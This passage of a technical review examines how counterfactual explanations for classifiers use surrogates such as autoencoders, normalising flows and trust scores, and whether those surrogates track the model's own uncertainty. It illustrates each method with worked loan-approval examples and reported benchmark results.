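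The autoencoder does very well on its training objective, keeping 99.3% of the total variance in the data. But nearly all of that variance is in income, and the autoencoder keeps only about a quarter of the variance in B, the one feature the classifier uses.

Its suggestion is also the less realistic one. The table gives densities relative to the average applicant's, assuming that the two features have a joint normal distribution.

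| | Raise B only | Follow the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Change in B (years) | 1 | 1 |
| Change in A (thousands of pounds) | 0 | 19.8 |
| Classifier's output | same | same |
| Squared reconstruction error | 1.0 | 0 |
| Relative density | 0.51 | 0.14 |

Applicants with one more year in their job earn only £5,000 more on average, and many earn no more. Changing B alone is therefore 3.7 times as likely under the true distribution as the other suggestion, but the autoencoder can't produce it. If the bank considers only models that use B, the two suggestions have the same model uncertainty but different reconstruction errors.

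Standardising the features first would halve the problem, since the autoencoder would then raise income by £10,000. A second latent number would remove it, but a linear autoencoder with two latent numbers reproduces every pair of values, so it rules nothing out. A designer has to choose a capacity between these extremes, and can't tell from the data alone which features the classifier needs.

### Prototypes and reconstruction error

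Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, search among the original features and use an autoencoder to penalise unrealistic results. Their explainer minimises

$$c\,L_{\text{pred}} + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\lVert x' - AE(x')\rVert_2^2 + \theta\lVert ENC(x') - \text{proto}\rVert_2^2$$

where δ is the change to the input. The first term moves the prediction away from the original class, and the next two keep the change small. The fourth is the reconstruction error, the difference between the counterfactual and the autoencoder's copy of it. An earlier method already used that term, but it ignores classes. In one of Van Looveren and Klaise's examples, the search turned a five into something the network called a three, but the autoencoder's copy of it was still clearly a five.

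The last term therefore draws the counterfactual towards the nearest prototype of a class other than the original one. To build the prototypes, the method uses the explained model to label a sample of the training data. For each class, it then averages the latent representations of the few examples nearest to the original input. The explained model thus affects the prototypes as well as the prediction term, but an example with a predicted probability of 51% counts as much towards a prototype as one with 99%.

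To measure how realistic the results are, Van Looveren and Klaise train a separate autoencoder on each class and compute a ratio they call IM1:

$$\text{IM1} = \frac{\lVert x' - AE_{\text{new class}}(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x' - AE_{\text{old class}}(x')\rVert_2^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A low score means the new class's autoencoder reproduces the counterfactual better than the old class's does. The poor three scored 1.81, and a convincing six that the full method made from another digit scored 1.04.

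They generated 1,500 counterfactual digits with each version of the formula. The mean IM1 was 1.56 without the autoencoder terms, 1.36 with the reconstruction error and 1.16 with the prototype term instead. It was lowest, at 1.10, when they kept the prototype term and removed the prediction term.

They removed the prediction term for speed. When an explainer can only query a model, estimating the gradient for 784 pixels takes 1,568 predictions per step. Without the term, the explainer uses the model only to label the sample and check whether the class has changed. Two networks that agree on these labels would get the same counterfactual, even if their uncertainty differed greatly. So the version with the best IM1 also uses the least information from the explained model.

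IM1 is also a flawed measure of realism. Because it is a ratio, an image scores about 1 whether both autoencoders reproduce it with an error of 4 or an error of 40. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) shows digits from the prototype method that look less realistic than its own but have a much better (lower) IM1. When Schut and colleagues reran the prototype method on digits, it scored 1.12, and a standard adversarial attack scored 1.11. On breast-cancer records, the attack scored 1.06 and the prototype method 2.81, although Van Looveren and Klaise had reported scores below 1 for their method on those data. Schut and colleagues fixed the target class in advance, which makes the task harder and may explain part of the difference for digits. They also dropped a companion score, IM2, because it did not differ significantly between real data and junk.

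The prototype method is also the autoencoder-based explainer in Delaney and colleagues' dropout test. The network was less confident about the method's counterfactuals than about nearest unlike neighbours. For the misclassified five, its prediction was also less stable, with a standard deviation over the dropout passes of 0.30 for the counterfactual and 0.03 for the nearest unlike neighbour. Terms that draw a counterfactual towards the data evidently don't guarantee a confident or stable prediction.

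### Reducing uncertainty with CLUE

A designer can also use a generative model together with the explained model's uncertainty. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, start from an input on which a Bayesian neural network is uncertain and look for a similar one on which it is more certain. The difference between the two shows which features cause the uncertainty. Their method, CLUE, minimises

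$$H\big(y \mid G(z)\big) + d\big(G(z),\, x\big)$$

where H is the entropy of the network's prediction, or the standard deviation in regression. The first term comes entirely from the explained model. The VAE again limits where the search can go.

This limit is useful because the network's uncertainty estimate also has weaknesses. When Antorán and colleagues changed an ambiguous digit directly, taking one step in the direction that reduced the entropy fastest, they got a noisy image that the network was confident about. Searching through the VAE instead repaired the lower part of the digit.

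But the VAE can also change the uncertainty by itself. Antorán and colleagues encoded and decoded uncertain digits with VAEs of different capacities. With low-capacity VAEs, this significantly reduced the network's entropy before any search. The resulting explanations highlighted details that the VAE could not reproduce and that were unrelated to the network's uncertainty. As capacity increased, the reconstructions kept more of the original uncertainty and the changes became smaller, while the final entropy stayed the same. The two-feature example has the same fault because its autoencoder discards most of the variation in B.

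A test on artificial data shows when searching in latent space helps. Antorán and colleagues generated the data from another model so that they knew the true outcome probabilities. They scored each method from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) on how much uncertainty it removed relative to the size of the change. They compared CLUE against a single gradient step and against U-FIDO, which replaces only selected features with values from a generative model.

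| | Digits, epistemic | Digits, aleatoric | Law students, epistemic | Law students, aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| U-FIDO | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| CLUE | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

CLUE did best on the digits, which have 784 features, but U-FIDO did better on the law students' records, which have four. Antorán and colleagues think U-FIDO does well on small problems because it can leave features unchanged. A bank that uses only a few features is closer to the law students' case.

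CLUE returns one counterfactual per search. A follow-up, *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021), finds several within a fixed distance of the original input in latent space.

### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is a generative model that also gives each input a probability density. It learns an invertible function h that turns the data into a simple distribution, usually a standard normal. The density then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

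$$\log p(x) = \log p_z\big(h(x)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the density of the transformed input. The second corrects for how much h stretches or compresses the space around x.

Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, use such a density in an explainer called PLACE. It searches an autoencoder's latent space and adds up four penalties: for missing the desired class, for moving far in latent space, for looking different from the original, and for having a low density under the flow for the desired class. Only the first penalty uses the explained classifier:

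$$\max\big(0.5 + \epsilon - p(y' \mid x'),\; 0\big)$$

In the experiment with photographs of faces, ε was 0.05, so the penalty is zero once the classifier gives the desired class a probability of 55%. The total uncertainty at that point is 0.99 bits. Above 55%, the classifier no longer influences the search, which can end at that point with a high density.

The classifier for the faces predicted whether a person was smiling. Lenkiewicz and colleagues compared PLACE with REVISE and Clarity on density and two measures of image quality, FID and LPIPS. FID compares the generated images with real ones as a group, and LPIPS measures how different a counterfactual looks from its original, with lower scores being better on both.

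| | Log density | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | −2,210 | 105 | 0.24 |
| REVISE | −1,909 | 443 | 0.95 |
| PLACE | −1,951 | 124 | 0.21 |

REVISE has the highest density but by far the worst image quality, so an explainer that used the flow to choose among the three would pick the images that look least like real faces. On handwritten digits, PLACE has the highest density, but it maximises that density during its search. All counterfactuals in both experiments reached the desired class. Lenkiewicz and colleagues did not measure the classifier's epistemic uncertainty, so their results don't show whether density tracks it.

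*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a flow on how far the classifiers in an ensemble agree about each example. The user sets the required level of robustness with a single parameter, and the explainer looks for inputs with a high density at every permitted level of agreement. This density should track epistemic uncertainty more closely than one learned from the inputs alone, but how closely depends on whether the ensemble resembles the explained model.

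### Diffusion models and newer flows

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. Kirilenko and colleagues describe how an explainer can guide these steps with a classifier. By Bayes' rule, the direction that makes an image more likely for class y' is the sum of two parts:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y') = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y' \mid x)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first part, and the explained classifier supplies the second. For a two-class model with score s and probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the second part equals (1 − p) times the gradient of s. At a probability of 99%, it is only 1% of that gradient. If the classifier is overconfident, its influence fades early and the diffusion model determines most of the remaining changes.

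*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffusion method called DVCE that also uses a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial attacks. When the two classifiers' gradients point in very different directions, DVCE moves the robust classifier's gradient close to that of the explained classifier. This avoids meaningless changes to pixels, but part of the explanation comes from a classifier that did not make the decision being explained.

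CounterFlow learns to move an image directly from one class to another. It groups the training images by the class the explained classifier predicts, then pairs each image with its nearest neighbour from the target class in a VAE's latent space. Training encourages CounterFlow to follow the straight path between the two and, increasingly towards the end of the path, to reach a high probability for the target class. Once trained, CounterFlow produces a counterfactual by following the learned path, with no search guided by the classifier. If the bank retrains its model, the old paths may therefore no longer fit. Sevellec and colleagues evaluate validity, plausibility and the amount of computation required.

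Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, also generate whole paths. Their VAE represents each class by several typical points in latent space, and the explainer moves from the input towards one of them. The user can stop early for a small change or continue for a more typical result. The direction of the path depends on the VAE, so two classifiers explained with the same VAE and the same typical point would get the same path, even if one classifier were uncertain along most of it.

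### When unfamiliar data get a higher likelihood

Rejecting low-density inputs assumes that a generative model gives unfamiliar inputs a lower density than familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a flow called Glow on one image dataset and measured the likelihood it assigned to images from another. The table gives the average number of bits per dimension each model needs to encode an image, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

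| Training data | Test images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |

In both cases the unfamiliar images have higher likelihoods. Each colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference of 1.075 bits per dimension is about 3,300 bits per image. Any likelihood threshold that accepts most animals and vehicles will also accept most house numbers, although a classifier trained on animals and vehicles has no correct label for them.

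The whole distribution of likelihoods was higher, so a few extreme images could not explain the result. VAEs and a model that generates images pixel by pixel failed in the same way. The failure is not symmetric, however, because a flow trained on house numbers did not give animals and vehicles a higher likelihood. *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2021) later found the same problem in a newer kind of flow.

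Nalisnick and colleagues examined the two terms of the flow's formula separately. The transformed house numbers had a slightly lower density, as they should, but the stretching term outweighed this. Flows in which the stretching term is the same for every input still failed, and the researchers traced the difference in these flows largely to the variances of the two collections.

Inputs that vary less than the training data can fall in an empty region near the centre of the distribution and get a higher density than any real example. For instance, a standard normal distribution with 1,000 features is densest at its centre, but a typical draw lies about √1000 ≈ 31.6 units away, where the natural log of the density is 500 lower. Blurry images could get a high density in this way, which may be why REVISE's poor faces did, though Lenkiewicz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

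These experiments compare entire image datasets. A counterfactual usually stays much closer to the training data, and an error this large is less likely for tabular data with few features. Still, the experiments show that a high likelihood is not enough to establish data support, let alone low model uncertainty.

### Density depends on how the features are encoded

Better training would not fully solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even an exactly correct density can rank the same inputs in different orders depending on how they are represented.

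Suppose the density of applicants is 0.00002 per pound at an income of £20,000 and 0.00001 per pound at £60,000, so the first income looks twice as typical. If the bank records the logarithm of income instead, the change-of-variables formula multiplies each density by its income, which gives 0.4 and 0.6. The second income then looks more typical, although the applicants are the same.

If the bank converts a decision tree's cut-offs to logarithms as well, every applicant stays in the same leaf and keeps the same probability and uncertainty. So the proxy's ranking can reverse while the model's uncertainty is unchanged.

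Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under weak assumptions, some invertible re-encoding of the data makes the density equal everywhere, so it can't distinguish between inputs. Another re-encoding can produce almost any density ranking by changing a single feature. A common alternative is to accept inputs whose log density is near the average. This excludes the centre of a high-dimensional normal distribution, where few samples fall, but it also depends on the encoding.

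The result matters for PLACE, which measures density in latent space. Two autoencoders could produce the same images from different latent coordinates, and their flows could then rank the same counterfactuals differently, even if each flow estimated its density perfectly.

Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density works only with further assumptions, and that users should state them. A bank might have a good reason to use the logarithm of income, for example if a rise from £20,000 to £40,000 matters as much as one from £40,000 to £80,000. That reason comes from knowledge about incomes and can't be derived from the density.

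### The case for surrogates

A surrogate can still provide information that the explained model lacks. CLUE's noisy digit shows that even a Bayesian network can be confident about an unrealistic input, as can the ReLU networks discussed earlier. In such cases, the surrogate may be the better guide.

A generative model can also learn from unlabelled examples, and Antorán and colleagues note that this makes it possible to train a powerful one when the classifier's own training set is small. A bank, for example, has application forms from everyone who applied, but repayment records only for the people it lent to. A generative model trained on all the forms covers more of the applicants, which makes it a worse proxy for the classifier's uncertainty. A counterfactual among the refused applicants may be typical under the generative model, even though the classifier has no repayment records there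 and its epistemic uncertainty should be high.

Realistic results may also be easier for people to use. Antorán and colleagues tested this with machine-learning graduate students. Each participant saw one person's record on which the network was uncertain and a similar one on which it was certain, then predicted whether the network would be certain about a third. Ten participants answered 18 questions for each way of choosing the certain record. They were right 82% of the time with records from CLUE, 62% with real records chosen by other people, 62% with random ones, and 53% with records from a single gradient step. CLUE uses both the network's uncertainty and a VAE, so we can't tell from the study how much the VAE contributed. The gradient step uses the same uncertainty without a VAE, but its much cruder search could also explain its lower score.

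The study measured how well people could predict the network's uncertainty, not whether the records looked realistic. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) defines plausibility from a human perspective but then interprets it technically as lying within the data manifold. People's judgements of plausibility can differ from the surrogate's estimates, as they probably would for REVISE's faces.

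The surrogate's influence may help an applicant who wants a realistic goal, but it may hinder a developer who wants to find faults in a classifier, because the surrogate can hide faults by excluding the inputs where they occur. *Counterfactual Training*, which feeds counterfactuals back to a model as it learns, also prefers another explainer to REVISE, because a model can't learn much about its own mistakes from examples that depend largely on the quality of a surrogate.

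## Do trust scores track a model's uncertainty?

Most surrogates learn what the data look like without using the explained model's predictions. A trust score does use them, by comparing an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the other classes. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* to find a classifier's mistakes, and Delaney and colleagues later recommended it for judging counterfactuals.

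### How the score works

The first step removes outliers from each class in the training data. It measures how far each example is from its k-th nearest neighbour in the same class and drops the fraction α with the largest distances. Jiang and colleagues set k to 10 and chose α by cross-validation. If H_c contains the remaining examples of class c, and ŷ is the class the model predicts for x, the trust score is

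$$\xi(x) = \frac{\min_{c \neq \hat y}\, d(x, H_c)}{d(x, H_{\hat y})}$$

where d(x, H_c) is the distance from x to the nearest example in H_c. A score above 1 means that x is closer to the predicted class than to any other. A score below 1 means that a nearest-neighbour classifier using the same examples would have chosen a different class.

Suppose the nearest borrower who repaid is 1 unit from an applicant, and the nearest who defaulted is 2 units away. The trust score is 2 if the model predicts that she will repay and 0.5 if it predicts that she will default.

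Because the trust score uses class labels, it can flag an approved applicant in the middle of a dense group of defaulters, which the Local Outlier Factor misses. If the nearest defaulter is 0.1 units away from her and the nearest borrower who repaid is 1 unit away, her trust score is 0.1. Without the filter, a single borrower in that group who happened to repay could give her a very high score.

### What the theorem guarantees

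The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts the most likely class under the true distribution, so no other classifier with the same features makes fewer errors on average. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the trust score shows whether a model agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier.

Their conditions allow each class to lie near a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the data have features, with a share of noise smaller than α. The density has to change in a regular way at the edge of each class's high-density region, every class needs a positive probability, and the training set has to be large enough. The main condition is about the true high-density regions, M_c. For some margin γ, every input x and every pair of classes i and j, it requires that

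$$\frac{d(x, M_i)}{d(x, M_j)} < 1 - \gamma \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P(i \mid x) > P(j \mid x)$$

In other words, a class whose region is clearly closer must also be more likely. If h is the model and h* the Bayes-optimal classifier, then with high probability, and apart from a correction for the finite sample,

$$\xi(x) < 1-\gamma \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) \neq h^*(x), \qquad \xi(x) > \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) = h^*(x)$$

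With γ = 0.2, a score below 0.8 means the model disagrees with the best classifier, and a score above 1.25 means it agrees. The theorem does not cover scores in between.

Once the regions are known, this follows quickly from the main condition. A score below 0.8 means that another class is clearly closer, and therefore more likely, than the predicted one. A score above 1.25 means that the predicted class is clearly closer than any other. The harder part of the proof shows that the filtered examples recover the regions, with an error that depends on the dimension of the surface rather than on the number of features.

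Jiang and colleagues point out that the trust score does not necessarily predict misclassification, because even the best classifier may often be wrong in some regions. If 55% of applicants like x repay, the best classifier predicts repayment. A model that makes the same prediction can have a high trust score, although the prediction is wrong for 45% of these applicants and the total uncertainty is 0.99 bits.

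The main condition must also hold for inputs far from any training example, where the bank has no outcomes to check it against. The theorem covers all classifiers at once, which is possible only because the score uses nothing from a classifier except its predicted label. The guarantee therefore concerns whether the prediction is the right one, not how uncertain the model is.

### Different uncertainty at the same score

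Because the trust score is a ratio of two distances, it cannot show by itself that an input is far from all the data. Distances of 2 and 1 give a score of 2, and so do distances of 200 and 100.

In the next example, a bank uses logistic regression to predict repayment from income alone. All its defaulters earned about £20,000, and all the borrowers who repaid earned about £40,000. The model gives even odds of repayment at £30,000, and the log-odds rise by 1 for every extra £5,000.

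| Income | Distance to repaid (£) | Distance to defaulted (£) | Trust score | Predicted chance of repaying | Total uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| £33,333 | 6,667 | 13,333 | 2.00 | 66% | 0.92 |
| £60,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 2.00 | 99.8% | 0.02 |
| £4 million | 3,960,000 | 3,980,000 | 1.01 | 100% | 0.00 |

The second and third applicants have the same score, but the model is very uncertain about one and almost certain about the other. The first and last also have nearly the same score. The first lies halfway between the classes, and the last is so far from both that its distances to them are almost equal, as happens with any input far enough from all the data. A score near 1 can therefore mean that the classes are hard to tell apart or that the input is unfamiliar.

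The score can also jump where the model's uncertainty hardly changes. Suppose two nearly identical applicants fall on opposite sides of a decision boundary, with predicted chances of repaying of 51% and 49%. If both are 1 unit from the nearest borrower who repaid and 2 units from the nearest defaulter, the first scores 2 and the second 0.5. Closest counterfactuals lie just across such boundaries, so a score of 2 can indicate that the data favour the new label even though the model gives it a probability barely above 50%.

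### A test on digits and clothes

Delaney and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested it on new digits and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images with the same size and greyscale format. The network classified 98.93% of the new digits correctly. For each image, they recorded the trust score, the softmax probability, a LOF result based on ten neighbours, and the mean and standard deviation of the predicted probability over 100 dropout passes.

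They computed the trust scores with the software that Seldon's *TrustScores* documents, using the distance to the tenth-nearest example of each class. They turned off the outlier filter and measured distances directly on all 784 pixels to make the comparison with dropout fair.

The clothes had significantly lower trust scores than the digits. Images that LOF classified as outliers had a mean score of 0.971, against 1.319 for the rest. The appendix also gives 0.971 as the mean for the clothes, so the outliers and the clothes may be nearly the same images. An image of trousers that the network classified as a seven with 99.21% confidence had a trust score of only 0.907.

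These results support using trust scores to detect unfamiliar inputs, at least when the inputs differ as much as digits and clothes do. They do not compare the scores with the network's uncertainty. LOF measures data support, and it used the same pixels and number of neighbours as the trust score, so some agreement between the two was likely.

The direct evidence on uncertainty is a correlation of about 0.78 between the trust score and the mean dropout prediction. Delaney and colleagues call this a strong monotonic relationship and conclude that trust scores are a useful proxy for uncertainty. They do not say which images the correlation covers. If it covers both digits and clothes, the difference between the two datasets could explain most of it.

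To see why, suppose both measures rank every digit above every piece of clothing but are unrelated within each collection. With equally many images of each kind, and ranks scaled to run from 0 to 1, the collections have average ranks of 3/4 and 1/4. The covariance of the ranks is then 1/16 and their variance 1/12, so the rank correlation is

$$\frac{1/16}{1/12} = 0.75$$

Real scores would overlap somewhat, but the example shows that a correlation close to 0.78 can arise without any agreement among the digits, which an explainer needs when it has to choose between two possible digits.

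The mean over dropout passes does not measure epistemic uncertainty, because it can be the same whether or not the passes agree. A correlation between the trust score and this mean therefore does not show whether the trust score tracks disagreement among the passes.

### Three ways to generate the counterfactuals

In their second experiment, Delaney and colleagues generated counterfactuals for the 107 digits that the network misclassified. They compared the nearest unlike neighbour and the prototype method with a version of Wachter and colleagues' search with a target probability of 50%.

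| Method | Mean probability | Standard deviation | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest unlike neighbour | 0.931 | 0.115 | 1.180 |
| Wachter-style search | 0.761 | 0.294 | 1.017 |
| Prototype method | 0.667 | 0.242 | 0.977 |

The trust score ranks the three methods in the same order as the mean probability. It agrees less well with the standard deviation, which is closer to epistemic uncertainty. The Wachter-style search has the highest standard deviation but a higher trust score than the prototype method. Three averages are too few to establish a pattern.

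The comparison also favours the nearest unlike neighbour. That method uses Euclidean distance between pixels to find a training image of the desired class, and the trust score uses the same distance to measure closeness to the predicted class. The Wachter-style search changed the images so little that their trust scores were almost identical to those of the original misclassified digits.

The prototype method's average of 0.977 is nearly the same as the 0.971 for clothes. Its counterfactuals were often blurry, but they were attempts at digits. A threshold that rejected most of the clothes would probably reject many of these counterfactuals too, and a developer could not tell from the score whether an image was ambiguous or did not belong to the data.

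### Independence from the model

Delaney and colleagues recommend dropout for explaining neural networks, and trust scores for checking how well explanations are grounded in the training data. Dropout requires a network with dropout layers. Trust scores can be computed for any model architecture from labelled data and the predicted class, without gradients or an autoencoder, so researchers can use them to compare explainers across different kinds of model. Trust scores have also been extended to regression.

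Sokol and colleagues object to proxies that ignore the kind of model being explained, because such scores cannot reflect uncertainty that depends on the model. The disagreement is partly about what the score is for. A score that stays the same when the model changes is useful for comparing how well counterfactuals fit the data. But Delaney and colleagues also call trust scores a good proxy for uncertainty, and the objection to that claim is strong. An experiment with a single network cannot answer it, because it does not show how the score behaves when the model's uncertainty changes but the data stay the same.

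A trust score can be made less independent of the model. Jiang and colleagues note that the distances can be computed from any representation of the data, including a network's internal layers. If those layers are used, the score reflects which inputs the network has learned to represent as similar, but computing it requires access to the network, and scores are no longer comparable across models.

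### Finding errors in image classifiers

Most later studies test how well low trust scores identify wrong predictions, often in comparison with the model's highest softmax probability. These tests give only indirect evidence of whether trust scores agree with the model's uncertainty. If the trust score and the softmax probability ranked inputs identically, they would find the same errors, so when the trust score does much better or worse, the two must rank many inputs differently.

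In Jiang and colleagues' tests on five small data sets, the trust score was consistently better than the model's confidence at identifying both correct and incorrect predictions, for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. This supports using the score to check a model, but it is evidence against treating the score as a copy of the model's reported confidence. The advantage shrank as a network trained longer and became more accurate. On larger image collections, the score did little or no better than the model's confidence, and Jiang and colleagues call the result for photographs in 100 classes "essentially a negative result".

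Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) reported a less favourable result in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*. The table shows how well three scores ranked a network's errors as more suspicious than its correct predictions, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. The dropout score is the entropy of the average prediction.

| Data and network | Softmax | Dropout | Trust score |
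|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one hidden layer | 37.7 | 38.2 | 52.2 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 35.1 | 38.5 | 35.9 |
| House numbers, convolutional | 48.2 | 43.9 | 43.3 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 45.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 72.0 | 72.6 | 66.8 |
| Road scenes | 48.5 | 49.4 | 20.4 |

The trust score clearly helped only for the simplest network. With a different network on the same digits, it lost nearly all of its advantage. The result for road scenes is less informative because every pixel counts as an example, and Corbière and colleagues had to use a small random sample of pixels to keep the computation manageable. A network they trained to predict the probability of the true class beat all three scores in every comparison.

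They suggest that distances to neighbours become less meaningful in high-dimensional spaces. A simplified calculation shows how this affects the trust score. Suppose that near an applicant 70% of borrowers repaid and 30% defaulted, evenly mixed. In D dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest member of a group is proportional to the group's density to the power −1/D. If the model predicts repayment, the ratio of the typical distances is

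$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/D}$$

If 70% had repaid, the ratio is 2.33 for D = 1, 1.09 for D = 10 and 1.01 for D = 100. If 99% had repaid, the ratios would be 99, 1.58 and 1.05. In 100 dimensions, the scores for a 70% and a 99% chance of repaying therefore differ by only 0.04. Chance differences between neighbours can easily hide such a small gap. If the data lie near a surface, D is the dimension of that surface. The threshold a designer should set also depends on D, because a score of 1.5 is weak evidence with one feature and strong evidence with ten.

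The choice of representation may matter as much as the number of dimensions. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2020) gave every detection method the network's class scores before softmax instead of a larger set of features. For photographs in ten classes, the trust score reached 48.7, against 47.0 for softmax. Corbière and colleagues had found 38.1 against 45.4 for the same task and type of network. The trust score also beat softmax for a second network and for 100 classes, each time by less than 3 points.

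Qiu and Miikkulainen think the smaller set of features may explain the difference, though this is uncertain because Jiang and colleagues had seen little difference between layers. If they are right, the trust score does best on images when its distances come from the explained network, but it then loses the independence that Delaney and colleagues valued.

### Tests on tables of data

The bank's records have far fewer features than an image has pixels, so trust scores should suit them better. Qiu and Miikkulainen also ran the largest of these tests, with neural networks trained on 125 data sets from a public repository. They ranked eight error-detection scores on each data set, with 1 as the best rank. Softmax had a mean rank of 2.93, and the trust score had a mean rank of 3.92. The trust score's rank also varied the most, with a standard deviation of 2.45 compared with 0.89 for softmax.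 It came first on several data sets and last on others, both large and small.

The trust score did find some errors that softmax missed, so it can add useful information, but a bank would have to test it on its own records to see whether it does. Qiu and Miikkulainen's own method, which corrects the softmax probability with a Gaussian process, was significantly better than softmax on 87 data sets and never significantly worse. It was better than the trust score on 53 and worse on 16. Jiang and colleagues' consistent success with the trust score on five data sets now seems to partly reflect which five they chose.

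*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about confidence scores in general. In the earlier evaluations it reviews, elaborate scores rarely outperform simple ones based on a network's output.

Trust scores also have practical problems on tabular data. Seldon warns that neighbour-based methods may be unsuitable when features have very different scales, as income and age do. Its software offers a second outlier filter, which removes the examples whose class disagrees most with that of their neighbours. This filter can remove evidence of aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose 10% of the borrowers in a region defaulted and the rest repaid. Removing the tenth that disagree most with their neighbours could delete every defaulter there. An approved applicant's trust score would then rise sharply, even though her risk of default was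 still 10%. Jiang and colleagues included the filter in their code but did not test it.

### Recent uses of trust scores

Researchers still use trust scores to supply information that a model's probabilities lack. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) aims to make the coverage of prediction sets more even across inputs. The rank that the classifier gives the true class would help, but it is unknown for a new input. The method uses the trust score instead of this rank, on the grounds that a high score should mean agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier. This use is much closer to what the theorem supports than treating the score as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

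In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven automatic measures, including trust scores, with people's combined ratings of counterfactuals. They used the prototype method to explain boosted decision trees trained on data about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They showed 85 counterfactuals to 167 participants, who rated each for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail.

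The trust score was the only measure with a statistically significant correlation over all 85, at 0.307, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation in the ratings. For heart disease, no measure had a significant correlation. The direction of the correlation is also unclear, because the researchers treat positive correlations as a sign of preference, but the printed scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no". Unless they reversed the scale, which they do not mention doing, a positive correlation would mean people liked counterfactuals with high trust scores less.

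One of the other measures comes closer to the model's uncertainty. It multiplies the boosted trees' probability for the desired class by that of a separately trained random forest, so it is high only if both models are confident in that class. Its correlation with the combined ratings was below 0.1 in absolute value. Liedeker and colleagues compared this measure and the trust score with people's ratings but not with each other, so the study does not show whether the trust score was high for counterfactuals where both models were confident.

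## Are explanations better when they use the model's own uncertainty?

A counterfactual search can use the explained model's own uncertainty estimate instead of a proxy that might misrepresent it. Three groups of researchers have built explainers that do this. Their results depend heavily on how good the model's estimate is, and also on whether "better" means a more confident prediction, a more realistic input or closer agreement with what the model has learned.

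### Lowering uncertainty by raising one probability

Schut and colleagues start from Wachter and colleagues' search, but replace the distance term with the total uncertainty of an ensemble:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\ell(x', y') + h(x'), \qquad \ell(x', y') = -\log \bar p(y' \mid x')$$

Here p̄ is the ensemble's average prediction, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and h is the entropy of p̄. They then show that the explainer can drop h. The cross-entropy reaches its minimum of zero when the ensemble gives the desired class a probability of 1. All other classes then have a probability of 0, so the entropy is also at its minimum of zero. Minimising the cross-entropy therefore minimises the total uncertainty, along with its aleatoric and epistemic parts.

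The proof covers only this endpoint, which a softmax output never quite reaches, and the entropy can rise on the way there. Suppose an ensemble is split 50/50 between a 9 and a 7, and a small change to the image raises the 7 to 60% but spreads the remaining 40% evenly over the other nine digits. The entropy rises from 1 bit to 2.24 bits. At a probability of 99%, however, the entropy for ten classes can't exceed about 0.11 bits. Schut and colleagues use 99% as their stopping threshold, so the limits of the proof matter little in their experiments.

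The simplified objective has no term for closeness, so the search procedure has to keep the change small. Schut and colleagues adapt an adversarial attack that alters one feature at a time. At each step, the explainer computes how strongly each feature affects the ensemble's average loss, then moves the most influential one by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. It stops when the average probability reaches the threshold or the steps run out. For digits, one step is a fifth of the range from black to white, and each pixel can change at most five times. A bank could lock features that an applicant can't change.

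### What the ensemble and its training contribute

A 99% confidence threshold means little if the model is overconfident. Schut and colleagues therefore use ensembles of 50 networks for digits and 20 for tabular data, and add adversarial training. After each ordinary training step, they train the network on a batch that includes altered copies of the examples. For digits, the alterations are strong enough to fool an ordinary classifier 90% of the time. Schut and colleagues expect adversarial training to improve the uncertainty estimates and stop the networks from relying on patterns that look like noise to people.

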